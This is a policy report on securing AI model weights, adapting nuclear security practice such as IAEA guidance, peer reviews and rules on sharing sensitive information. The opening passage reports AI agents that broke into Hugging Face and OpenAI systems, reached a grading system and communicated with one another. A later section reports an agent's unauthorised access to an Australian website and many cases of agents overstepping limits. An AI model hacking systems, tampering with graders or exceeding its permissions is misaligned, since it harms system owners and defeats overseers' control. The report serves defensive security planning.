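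Other developers can learn from that finding without knowing which commands the agents ran. They can keep the grading system out of an agent's reach and raise an alarm when separate agents start to communicate. The reports also gave the public more information than an IPPAS mission does, because two outside organisations published findings under their own names. But Hugging Face had already revealed the attack, so OpenAI had less to lose from openness than a company whose break-in was not yet public.

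The case is also relevant to preventing theft, because controls that fail to contain an agent might also fail against a human intruder. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability. Developers that read the reports only for lessons about model behaviour could miss their lessons about security controls.

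### Who would check the developers?

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies. According to Holland & Knight, organisations such as METR would have continuing access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices, much as employees do. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

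Such evaluators could see far more than an IPPAS team that visits for two weeks, and they could notice if a company stopped following its own rules. But they would mainly examine safety, and the pledges do not commit the companies to a test of whether a thief could take the weights. A resident evaluator is also another insider whom a spy might bribe or impersonate.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic set a precedent in 2025, when they ran their own behavioural tests on each other's public models and published the results. This was peer review in the ordinary sense, but neither company had to show the other its security measures.

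On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's internal controls, a team to make sure they work, and outside audits. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are also meant to stop models from hacking or accessing systems without authorisation. They mostly concern how models behave. The accord is voluntary, so signatories would not break the law by hiring a lenient auditor.

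A state can require audits, and Illinois has passed a law on auditing AI developers. An audit reduces the risk that model weights will be stolen only if the auditor examines access to the weights as well as the company's safety policies. Audits for ordinary commercial security certificates come closer to examining this access, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends independent audits of security practices. But the company usually chooses which systems the auditor examines, and a certificate for the computers that hold customer records is little evidence that those holding the weights are secure.

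*AI Security Priorities* reports that experts from government, companies and research groups said better audits were needed. They ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among the field's priorities, and information and incident sharing second. Some of the paper's researchers work for Irregular, which sells such audits. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

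Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could give auditors a common standard. OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies want to launch the body by early 2027 as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

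The companies modeled their plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine its members and is supervised by a federal regulator, whereas the AI body would start without government oversight, and its enforcement powers remain undecided. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan by 李, adds that the incident rules would cover security as well as safety. It also reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first round of evaluations.

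In November 2026, ten AI companies and six governments endorsed a "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, agreed to allow some independent testing, follow common technical standards and give early warning of problems. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce the call.

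### Breaches that stayed private

Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

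Those reasons may have been sound for customers, but the breach also mattered to other developers. An intruder who finds employees discussing secrets on one company's chat system will probably look for the same thing at another. OpenAI could have warned its competitors about this risk without naming the flaw the hacker used. The Frontier Model Forum did not yet exist, and its members signed their sharing agreement almost two years after OpenAI's staff learned of the breach.

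Outsiders sometimes learn of a theft through court filings. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the indictment, he copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, then uploaded it to a personal account. Security teams at other companies could use this information to check for the same method, but dishonest employees could also use it to copy him.

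Disclosure is often delayed for incidents involving agents too. According to Fladgate, in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian website that publishes Medicare statistics, and the public heard about it from the Australian prime minister on 23 September. A company may take weeks to discover what an agent has done, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid the incident. Fladgate also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had overstepped acceptable limits. No company could usefully publish all of them, so someone has to decide which are serious enough to publish.

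California and the European Union have begun to set expectations for reporting security incidents, but they treat the theft of model weights differently. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could have no duty under that provision to report that a spy stole its best model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. The code is voluntary, but it explains how companies can meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. In both cases the reports go to regulators, so competitors may not learn about the incidents.

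Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticizes such companies for rarely specifying which extra security measures they would apply to their higher-risk models, or when.

### Nuclear functions and their AI counterparts

The table compares the nuclear arrangements with what AI developers and governments had publicly announced by late November 2026. Private arrangements may exist for some functions that appear to have no AI counterpart.

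| Nuclear function | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Published guidance (IAEA Nuclear Security Series) | American and British guidance, Frontier Model Forum briefs, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Little public detail on protecting weights, and no single text that laws and contracts cite |
| Public method for describing attackers | RAND's five classes of attacker | No regulator turns them into a secret threat description for each developer |
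| Exchange among practitioners (WINS) | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six companies instead of thousands of individual members |
| Shared collection of good practices (IPPAS database) | None | The Forum plans to share sensitive tools more widely |
| Visits by outside experts to review protection (IPPAS) | None | Developers have tested one another's models, not their defences |
| Regular evaluation of every operator, with ratings (INPO) | None | The planned standards authority might certify auditors |
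| Self-assessment of security culture | None | Developers train staff, but no common survey is public |
| Realistic mock attacks | Developers' own penetration tests | No government programme of regular tests, though researchers have proposed one |
| Incident database for governments (IAEA) | Reports under California law and the EU code | No shared database of weight thefts, and the American AI-ISAC had no launch date in February 2026 |
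| Treaty duty to protect material (Convention and Amendment) | None worldwide | The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models |
| National regulator that can close a site for poor security | None | Governments mostly rely on voluntary commitments |

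## When does sharing a security practice help an attacker?

Sharing a security practice does more harm than good when an attacker could use it and few other defenders could. This is true of the settings of one company's alarms, but usually not of a good method for vetting new staff. Much of what AI developers might tell one another falls between these two examples, so they need a way to weigh how much sharing it would help other defenders against how much it might help an attacker.

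### Why ciphers need fewer secrets than guards

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system should stay secure even if an enemy steals it. All the security must come from the key, a short secret that users can easily change. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, draws the general lesson that any security system should have few secrets, and that these should be easy to replace. A secret method meets neither condition, and CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity* explains that once an enemy discovers it, little protection remains and nobody can repair it.

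Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what designers should assume an enemy knows. In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, the cryptographer Schneier (2002) treats whether to publish as a separate decision. He thinks that for publication to help, enough outsiders must be able and willing to look for faults, and other people on the same side must need similar systems. Ciphers meet both conditions. Every cryptographic system he could think of that was developed in secret had flaws that outsiders found once they saw it.

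Sharing a guard schedule or an alarm threshold can help an attacker. A modern cipher key can have more than 10³⁸ possible values, but a guard who walks the fence once an hour can start at only sixty different minutes, and an intruder can learn which by watching for a night. Suppose a developer's network raises an alarm when anyone sends out more than 50 gigabytes in an hour. A thief who knows this can send 40 gigabytes an hour and copy two terabytes of model weights in 50 hours. The developer can't set the threshold near zero, because ordinary work would then trigger the alarm all day, so it has only a few sensible settings and must hide which one it uses. Sharing the setting would also have little benefit, because outside experts could not easily improve it without studying the company's normal traffic, and other companies with different traffic could not copy it.

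Schneier calls systems that depend on many secrets fragile. His main example is airline security, which depends on secrets such as the design of the cockpit door, the rules for searching passengers and the settings of the bomb detectors. Different groups know these secrets, which can't be reduced to a single key.

A developer can still reduce its dependence on secrets. If hardware limits the data leaving the building to ten gigabytes a day, copying the same weights takes 200 days, even for a thief who knows the limit. The developer can discuss a defence like that with its competitors much more safely than it can discuss the alarm threshold.

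### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the American law professor Peter Swire (2004) classifies disclosures into four types by how much they help attackers and defenders. He tried to work out when computer security experts are right that "there is no security through obscurity" and when the Second World War poster slogan "loose lips sink ships" applies instead. The examples in brackets apply his four types to AI developers.

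| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain (the data centre has a fence) | Open source (the code of a well-tested encryption program) |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military (the guards' schedule) | Information sharing (an unrepaired flaw that several companies have) |

Swire attributes the difference between armies and software companies to whether an attack is the first or one of many. His earlier paper, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, imagined a military base with hidden booby traps. The traps work well against soldiers who have never seen them, and those soldiers may not get a second chance. A hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times with little effort and learn from each failure, so a secret about the firewall soon loses its value. If many companies use the same product, the hacker can also buy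 a copy and practise on it.

Dave Aitel, who worked at the security company Immunity, objected that physical and computer security differ in kind. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" Aitel (2004) asked Swire, and contrasted this with knowing whether someone had stolen his chair. The contrast is relevant to model weights, since a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place. But it also strengthens Swire's point about repeated attacks, because attackers can keep probing if nobody notices them. A hacker can test an AI developer's public websites every day, whereas a spy who tries to bribe an employee risks arrest at the first attempt. Secrecy should therefore protect the controls on staff for longer than it protects the settings of a public website.

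The right audience also depends on the defenders. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and nobody can order them to improve. An army can identify its own units and give them orders, so it gains little from telling the public. The leading AI developers are few enough to warn one another privately, but they can't order one another to act on the warning.

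Attackers may also already know about a flaw. Swire thought open source advocates were assuming that outsiders had all the relevant information. A reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog disputed this and distinguished between a public market for such information, a restricted one among defenders, and an underground one. A flaw could be on sale in the underground market while honest companies have never heard of it, in which case keeping it secret protects only the criminals.

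### When openness helps both sides equally

Publishing a program's code makes its flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed that the help to attackers and the help to defenders can cancel out exactly.

His argument uses a result from software testing. After testers have spent *t* hours finding and fixing flaws in a large program, the chance that the next hour of testing exposes another is about *K/t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing makes the program about ten times harder to break.

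Suppose that keeping the code secret makes flaws five times harder to find, and take *K* as 1. If the code is open, then after 10,000 hours of testing an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If it is closed, the same testing achieves only what 2,000 hours would have achieved with open code, so more flaws remain. An attacker who could read the code would find one in about 2,000 hours, but secrecy makes his search five times slower too, so he also needs about 10,000 hours.

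This result requires four assumptions:

- The program has enough flaws for averages to be meaningful.
- The flaws are independent of one another and similar in kind.
- Testers and attackers find them at random.
- Defenders fix each flaw as soon as someone finds it.

Anderson expected real systems to break these assumptions, and thought the result was useful for identifying what gives attackers or defenders an advantage. Slow repair favours the attacker. According to research he cites, IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported them, and when he wrote, most network attacks exploited published flaws that already had a fix. Having many rare flaws also favours the attacker. If a system has a million flaws and each takes a billion hours to find on average, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who has worked for a million hours has only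 about a 0.1% chance of having found that flaw first.

Nearly all of the assumptions behind Anderson's result fail for a building protected by guards and locks. The building has too few weaknesses for averages to apply, intruders look for the worst one, and repairs can take months, as the broken camera at Y-12 showed. The result is therefore not a reason to publish a guard schedule.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared full and limited disclosure of software flaws and found that full disclosure made attacks begin sooner and spread faster. In a summary for an LSE blog, the researchers added that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks also ended sooner. They inferred that publicity had made defenders install countermeasures faster. This pattern is less comforting for model weights than for most targets. A company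 can recover from an early wave of spam, but a developer can't undo the copying of a model, so even a short period of exposure may be too long.

### How the IAEA grades sensitive information

Nuclear organisations have to make such decisions about thousands of documents. The IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025) is a draft that will replace the agency's 2015 guide. It recommends that a national authority grade information by the harm that could follow if someone disclosed it, altered it or made it unavailable, with stricter protection where the potential harm is greater. An example scheme has three levels: restricted, confidential and secret.

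Grading information is hard because the grader may not think like an attacker. A plant operator might see little value in the configuration of a safety control system, but a saboteur could find a weakness in it. The IAEA advises organisations to protect information according to the worst consequence it could have for anyone, but warns against grading too much information too highly, which costs money and conflicts with transparency policies.

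Withholding information can be dangerous. Engineers denied a crucial design detail for security reasons may build something that doesn't work properly. Promptly sharing news of a security incident increases the risk of a leak but may help others avoid greater harm. The IAEA therefore recommends that organisations first comply with the law and then weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks, but it gives no formula for doing so.

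The draft also warns that harmless pieces of information can become sensitive when combined. The maximum number of guards on duty is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know which plant or shift it refers to, but the attacker may be able to infer that from enough other documents. In an invented example, a plant's job advertisement gives the hours of the night shift, a supplier's brochure names the plant's camera model, and a planning application shows that builders will remove part of the north fence in June. Each document had a good reason to be public, but together they suggest when and where to break in.

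Small weaknesses can reveal large ones. If the badge reader at the visitors' car park gate has a fault, and the plutonium store uses the same model of reader, details of the fault are sensitive.

Protecting a document too strictly is an easier mistake to correct than sharing it too widely. An organisation can relax the protection later, but tightening it may achieve nothing once many people have copies. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, make the same point about AI research, where a laboratory can't take back a result it has published. This is a reason to wait in doubtful cases, though a thief could use the delay to rob a company that nobody warned.

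### A rule for deciding

A developer can make the comparison explicit by estimating six numbers. It should share a practice when:

recipients × adoption rate × risk reduction > leak probability × chance the attacker did not know × added risk

The left side is the number of thefts a year that sharing would prevent. It is the number of other companies that receive the practice, times the share that will adopt it, times the reduction in yearly thefts at each adopter. The right side is the number of thefts a year that sharing could cause. The added risk is the increase in yearly thefts, across all the companies, if an attacker learns something new.

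The figures below are invented. They compare a general method for vetting staff, such as speaking to former managers the applicant did not name, with one company's exact alarm settings.

| | Vetting practice | Alarm settings |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 5 | 5 |
| Adoption rate | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Risk reduction | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Expected thefts prevented a year | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Leak probability | 0.2 | 0.2 |
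| Chance the attacker did not know | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Added risk | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Expected thefts caused a year | 0.005 | 0.018 |

Sharing the vetting practice prevents ten times as many thefts as it causes. Even if a leak were certain, the harm would rise only to 0.025, half the benefit, so the company could publish the practice. Sharing the alarm settings causes 18 times as many thefts as it prevents. Sharing them would be worthwhile only if the probability of a leak were below about 1%, and few companies could promise that five competitors would be that unlikely to leak them. The company could instead share the idea behind the settings, such as comparing each transfer with what that employee normally sends. This idea is closer to the vetting practice because others can adapt it and it reveals no numbers.

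Nobody has good data on how often such secrets leak or what attackers already know, so the rule is most useful when the two sides differ so much that rough estimates are enough. For the vetting practice, doubling all three numbers on the right would raise the harm to 0.04, which is still less than the benefit. If the two sides are close, the company should first try to make a leak less likely, such as by telling fewer people or removing details.

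The rule counts thefts at all the companies, but the company that shares the practice may count only its own. If so, like a nuclear operator, it has little reason to share unless a theft at a competitor would hurt it too or it expects useful advice in return. Anderson cites economic research by Gal-Or and Ghose which found that large firms gain more from sharing security information than small ones, and that sharing is more valuable in competitive industries. Both findings suggest that the largest AI developers could benefit from sharing.

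### A flaw that six companies share

Suppose six companies use the same faulty program, and one warns the other five. The warning can protect those five if it stays private, but a leak endangers all six. In this example, the flaw would add 0.10 thefts a year at each company if attackers knew about it. There is a 30% chance that they already know or will find it within the year without help, so repairing it prevents an average of 0.03 thefts a year at each company. Nine out of ten companies that receive a warning repair the flaw. The chance of a leak is again 20%, and there is a 70% chance that a leak would tell attackers something new.

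| Companies with the flaw | Thefts prevented by a private warning | Thefts caused by a possible leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.135 | 0.084 |

If the company that found the flaw is the only one affected, a warning protects nobody and only creates risk. With two affected companies, the benefit and harm of a warning are almost equal. With six, the company that found the flaw should warn the others but not tell the public yet. Publishing the flaw before anyone has repaired it would make the leak certain and raise the harm to 0.42 thefts a year, three times the benefit.

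The expected harm from a leak also depends on how quickly the companies repair the flaw. The table assumes that a leak would endanger them for a whole year. If all six repaired the flaw within a month, the expected harm would fall from 0.084 to about 0.007.

A company that finds a flaw in a program should tell the program's supplier first, because often only the supplier can fix it. The company should also set a date for publishing the flaw, because the supplier may otherwise do nothing. Anderson describes one supplier that spent its entire notice period arguing about which department was to blame. The company will eventually have to publish the flaw if the program has thousands of other users whom nobody can warn privately.

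### Four classes of information

The rule and Swire's model suggest four classes for what an AI developer knows about security.

| Class | Who receives it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Anyone | Vetting methods, the need for two administrators to approve critical tasks, flaws that users have repaired |
| Share among members | Developers that have agreed to limits on its use | An unrepaired flaw that several of them have, payment details behind suspicious accounts, how an employee hid a theft |
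| Share bilaterally | The one supplier, developer or government agency that can act on it | A flaw in a supplier's product, signs that a suspect has moved to another developer |
| Withhold | Staff and testers who need it for their work | Alarm thresholds, guard schedules, names of employees who can approve large transfers, lists of unrepaired weaknesses |

The first two classes differ in the number of recipients. If each company has a 4% chance of leaking a warning, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 18% with five companies and 87% with fifty. Members also need to know what they may do with a warning. The IAEA suggests labels such as "no further distribution" or "distribution controlled by the originator", which a group of developers could also use.

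Someone who thinks like an attacker still needs to check material before publication. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum publishes its work on AI and nuclear threats only after expert review, partly because drawing attention to a danger can give someone an idea.

Withholding information mainly protects facts about a particular site, such as those in a nuclear plant's design basis threat. A developer may still need to show withheld information to people who test its defences, but a competitor rarely needs it.

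The right classification for a piece of information can change over time. A developer might report a new flaw to the supplier on Monday, to other developers on Thursday, and to the public a month later, after most users have installed the fix. The plan for moving a set of drives between buildings is highly sensitive until the drives arrive, and much less so afterwards. The IAEA recommends reviewing classifications regularly and handling sensitive information cautiously until someone has classified it. A developer that never lowered the classification of its most restricted information would eventually withhold lessons that it could safely share.

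### Collections as targets

Storing shared security information in one place can make a break-in more damaging. Suppose developers have sixty reports of weaknesses, stored separately, and each has a 2% chance of leaking in a year. They should expect to lose about one a year. If they put all sixty in a single database with a 2% annual chance of a break-in, the expected number is the same, but a successful intruder gets all the reports at once and can combine them, for example by using a flaw in one program to reach another program with a different flaw. The IAEA accordingly advises that a large collection of sensitive information may need stricter protection than its individual parts.

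Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI laboratories keep some research findings in private, time-stamped repositories and release them to others when needed. A similar repository for security weaknesses would attract spies. Its members could limit the damage from a breach by deleting reports once the weaknesses are fixed, storing reports on different subjects separately, and omitting company names. The IPPAS Good Practices Database is a less attractive target because it omits the reviewers' recommendations.

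An intruder could also alter the recommended settings in a shared guide so that every company that followed it would weaken its own defences. Members should therefore be able to check who wrote each entry and whether anyone has changed it since.

### Uniform defences

Successful sharing can make companies' defenses more alike, so an attacker who defeats one may be able to defeat them all. Banks had this problem with the processors that protect cash machine PINs. For years, few people outside the payment industry examined these devices. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and according to Anderson the technology became largely ineffective.

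Different defences aren't always safer than identical ones. Suppose six companies each have a 5% chance of losing a dangerous model through a flaw in their defences. If their defences are different and fail independently, the chance that at least one company loses its model is about 26%. If their defences are identical and fail together, the chance is only 5%, but all six would lose their models at once. A terrorist group may need only one dangerous model, so the public might be safer with identical defences, provided they are at least as strong as the separate ones. An intelligence agency that wants every company's research would benefit more from identical defences.

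Whether companies should use the same defence also depends on the kind of defence. If six companies each invent their own cipher, the ciphers will probably all be bad, so the companies should use one that has been publicly tested. But they lose little by choosing different alarm thresholds and patrol times, and an attacker who has learned one company's choices must then start again at the next.

### Attackers who use AI to combine fragments

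The IAEA's warning about fragments becomes more serious as AI models make fragments easier to collect and compare. A capable model could search a developer's job advertisements, its engineers' conference talks, suppliers' brochures and court records in an afternoon, when a person might need weeks to read them, and list every mention of a monitoring product or a shift change. Swire discussed in 2004 how search engines were already enlarging the public domain. AI models can also draw inferences from what they find, but an attacker would have to check these because models may invent connections.

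This changes both harm estimates in the rule. The attacker is more likely to know a given fact already, because he can work out more from public sources, so keeping some facts secret achieves less. But a new fact can also add more risk than before, if it fills the last gap in what he has pieced together. A company that grades each document separately will miss this second effect.

Developers can run the same search on themselves. Before an engineer gives a talk, a reviewer could ask a model what someone might learn by combining the slides with everything the company has already published. If the slides show that staff check alerts only on weekday mornings, and an old job advertisement names the alarm system, the engineer can leave out the times. The model and its results also need protection, since a list of the most revealing combinations would save an attacker the work of finding them.

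Attackers can also obtain fragments of information by asking for them. The IAEA warns that a common technique is to send requests to different people in the same organisation and combine their answers. It recommends that one central office handle all such requests if possible. AI developers that share information through several groups could also use a central office to keep track of what the company has already told each group.

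## Which nuclear mechanisms could AI developers adopt, and with what changes?

AI developers could copy the IAEA's culture self-assessment almost unchanged, because a company can carry it out without revealing its secrets. Expert review would need the most changes but would also add the most, since developers have no public equivalent of an IPPAS mission. Tiered guidance and a practitioners' institute fall between the two.

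How well each mechanism would transfer depends on five conditions. Advisers should not work for a competitor of the company they advise. All participants should have the same kind of attacker in mind. A company must be able to show enough of its security to get useful advice without helping a thief. The guidance has to keep up with the technology, and companies need a reason to take part.

| Condition | Expert review | Tiered guidance | Practitioners' institute | Culture self-assessment |
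|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who are not competitors | Hard to find | Less important, because the text is public | Members are competitors, so neutral staff must run it | The company's own staff do the work |
| Shared threat description | Host and reviewers choose one of RAND's five classes | RAND's classes | Fictional attackers | Staff need a short, convincing account |
| Information safe to show | Procedures and samples | Anything in the text | General methods | Results stay inside |
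| Keeping pace | Yearly visits | Technical pages that expire | Workshops at short notice | Habits change slowly, but questions need updating |
| Reason to take part | Weak unless customers or insurers ask | Saves work | Useful advice | Finds problems that managers missed |

### Expert review on request

IPPAS can recruit from dozens of countries because a Finnish regulator, for example, does not compete with a Canadian reactor operator. But many of the people who best understand frontier models work for a few companies that compete fiercely. A visiting engineer from a rival would see how many chips the host has and might guess what it is training, and she would remember this even if she had signed a confidentiality agreement.

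Developers would therefore have to recruit reviewers from elsewhere, such as banks, defence laboratories and government cyber agencies, or from among people who left AI companies some time ago. Outsiders would know less about AI, but much of the work of protecting model weights is standard security practice, such as limiting who can log in to a server. Commercial security testers also have the right skills, but a firm that hopes the host will hire it again has an incentive to soften its criticism.

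A nuclear team can visit the building where the plutonium is, but one model's weights may be in several data centres at once, some owned by cloud companies that would also have to agree to a visit. An AI review should therefore cover every complete copy of one model instead of one site. It also needs to happen more often. A plant's fence may be much the same when an IPPAS team returns after four years, but an AI developer will probably have replaced the model, the computers and many of the staff by then.

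### Tiered public guidance

The IAEA separates lasting principles from details that can change, and this division would suit AI well. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a mix of sources, including an American government catalogue of security controls, a commercial audit standard and RAND's own 2024 report. With a single set of tiers, from principles down to details, a new security manager could see which text to read first.

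The table shows how a single idea might run through four tiers. The examples and intervals are invented.

| Tier | Example | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | No one person should be able to copy a complete set of weights | Every five years |
| Recommendations | Two administrators should approve any export of weights | Every two years |
| Implementing guide | How to choose two approvers who do not report to the same manager | Every year |
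| Technical guidance | How to set up double approval in a particular storage program | With each new version of the program |

The IAEA's way of reaching agreement would be too slow for the lower tiers. A committee open to every member state can spend ten years on a revision, while a storage program may change several times a year. National agencies can be slow too. Mitch and colleagues cite a review which found that the US Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and that people at some plants no longer considered it relevant.

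A small editorial board could keep the technical pages current by giving each one an expiry date and withdrawing it if nobody had confirmed by then that the advice still worked. Companies might follow such guidance simply because it saves them from writing their own. *AI Security Priorities* surveyed just over twenty experts, who ranked an open collection of trusted tools and guidance as the most cost-effective of the projects they considered. With so few respondents, the ranking shows interest rather than proven value.

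### A practitioners' institute

AI developers could easily adopt WINS's exercises, which use fictional scenarios. An institute for AI could ask security managers what they would do if a contractor's account sent 300 gigabytes abroad overnight, and nobody would have to describe their own network.

WINS's system of anonymous examples would work less well for AI developers because there are so few of them. Many listeners may know which company is meant by "a developer that rents its largest data centre", whereas "a plant with an old alarm system" could be any of hundreds. Membership of an AI equivalent should therefore extend to cloud companies, chip makers and others that guard valuable data, which would make guessing harder and bring in people with more experience of dealing with spies.

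WINS's broad membership suits general advice, but an AI institute would also need a smaller group to discuss recent attacks. That group should be limited to people whose employers vouch for them and who have a use for the information.

The Frontier Model Forum could host such an institute, and some of the nuclear security experts it met at its 2025 workshops could teach there. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports that the two groups had had little contact before. People who design protection against insiders at nuclear plants could also advise AI companies on guarding against dishonest engineers. The main difficulty would be independence, because an institute run by the Forum would rely for money on the companies whose practices it might need to criticise, whereas WINS gets much of its money from governments.

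### Culture self-assessment

An AI developer could follow the IAEA's six assessment stages without outside help and keep the results private. Most of the indicators would need only small changes. A survey might ask staff to respond to the statement "When I no longer need access to model weights, I lose it within a week." The assessment team could then compare the answers with the access records, as a nuclear plant can compare answers about repairs with its maintenance log.

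The IAEA's model rests on the belief that a credible threat exists, which may be weaker at AI companies. Nuclear guards work behind fences and know what a thief would want, whereas AI researchers often come from universities, where people build careers by sharing ideas, and can see security as an obstacle. According to Mitch and colleagues, former employees of leading AI companies have described a lax attitude to safety and security, driven by fear of slowing down. Former employees may be unusually critical, but a company could survey its current staff to find out whether they agree.

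The method also assumes that people do the work. AI agents may now handle code and data with permissions much like an employee's, and companies can't use a questionnaire to find out whether an agent will refuse a suspicious request. They would have to test that directly and limit what agents can access. The experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked rules for agents' permissions third in importance.

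### A two-week review of one developer

The review below is for Merrow, an invented developer that wants advice on protecting its best model. The review is this report's own design, and nobody has tested it. Curtis's remark about AI did not include a plan for reviewing developers.

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks before | Merrow and the organisers agree on the model, the sites, the attackers to assume and the form of the public statement |
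| Days 1–2 | The team finds out where every complete copy of the weights is |
| Days 3–5 | Interviews and checks of who has access |
| Days 6–7 | A test theft, using a dummy file |
| Days 8–9 | The team writes its advice, and Merrow corrects errors of fact |
| Day 10 | The team presents its report to the chief executive and a board member |
| Three months later | Two reviewers check the urgent recommendations |
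| One year later | The full team returns |

Merrow's chief executive requests the review with the board's approval, because a security manager may not have the budget to act on the advice. The request goes to a small independent secretariat, which fills the IAEA's role in IPPAS. Every participating developer pays the secretariat the same yearly fee, whether or not it hosts a review that year, so the secretariat does not lose money by sending a critical team.

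The secretariat picks seven people. They might include a former head of security at a bank, two officials from a government cyber agency, a nuclear industry expert on insider threats, and specialists in data centres, cloud software and access control. Members may not own shares in a competing developer or work for one in the two years before or after the review. Merrow can reject up to three candidates without giving a reason. An IPPAS host can refuse anyone, but a company with that power could hold out for a friendly team.

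**What the reviewers may see.** Merrow chooses to have its security judged against attacks by criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, the attackers at RAND's level SL3. The team can read Merrow's security policies, network diagrams and reports of past incidents on site. It can't see the model weights, training methods, release plans or exact alarm settings.

The reviewers can learn a good deal from samples. Suppose 400 accounts can read the weights and 20 of them belong to people who no longer need access. Merrow replaces the names with numbers and lets the reviewers pick 45 accounts at random. The reviewers have about a 91% chance of catching at least one of the 20, and Merrow doesn't have to give anyone a full list of people an attacker might bribe. If they find one, Merrow can search the remaining accounts itself.

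For the test theft, Merrow prepares a file of random numbers as large as the weights and protected in the same way. The reviewers choose when Merrow's own testers will try to smuggle it out, without telling the security staff on duty. They watch to see whether anyone notices and how long it takes to stop the transfer. A good result would be better evidence than a written policy, though it would not prove that Merrow could stop every thief, since a real one might choose another route.

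The reviewers write their report on Merrow's computers and take no notes home, and Merrow keeps the only copy. The IAEA keeps a copy of each mission report, but a central store of weaknesses at every leading AI company would be too attractive to spies. Instead, the secretariat keeps a numbered list of deadlines that doesn't describe the weaknesses, and a digital fingerprint of the report, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. When the team returns, it can recalculate the code to check that Merrow is showing it the original.

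If the team finds a flaw in another company's product, Merrow must warn the supplier within a week. It can then pass the warning to other developers under the existing limits on sharing among members.

The team returns after a year, or sooner if Merrow trains a model that needs stronger protection. Visiting each of six developers yearly would require 42 reviewer places a year, compared with roughly 20 to 36 for IPPAS, so the secretariat might have to start with three reviews a year. Hosts would also need to prepare much faster than Sandia did, so a first review should cover only one model.

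A dishonest company could still deceive the team, for example by hiding a copy of the weights or leaving accounts off the list. The design works best for a company that wants to find its weaknesses but has trouble seeing them from inside.

### Keeping advice from looking like a certificate

Merrow's sales staff will be tempted to tell customers that independent experts have approved its security. Officials in Pakistan and the United States presented their IPPAS missions in much the same way.

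The secretariat can prevent some of this by publishing a statement whose wording it fixes before the review starts. It might read: "From 3 to 14 May, seven reviewers advised Merrow on protecting one model against criminals and insiders. They did not determine whether a thief could steal the model." The statement would name the reviewers but include no praise, grade or logo. A year later, the secretariat would update the statement to say whether Merrow had completed the urgent recommendations on time.

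It should not publish the number of recommendations. Readers would assume that a company with eleven recommendations was less secure than one with six, although it may have been more open with its reviewers. Companies would then press reviewers to combine several recommendations into one.

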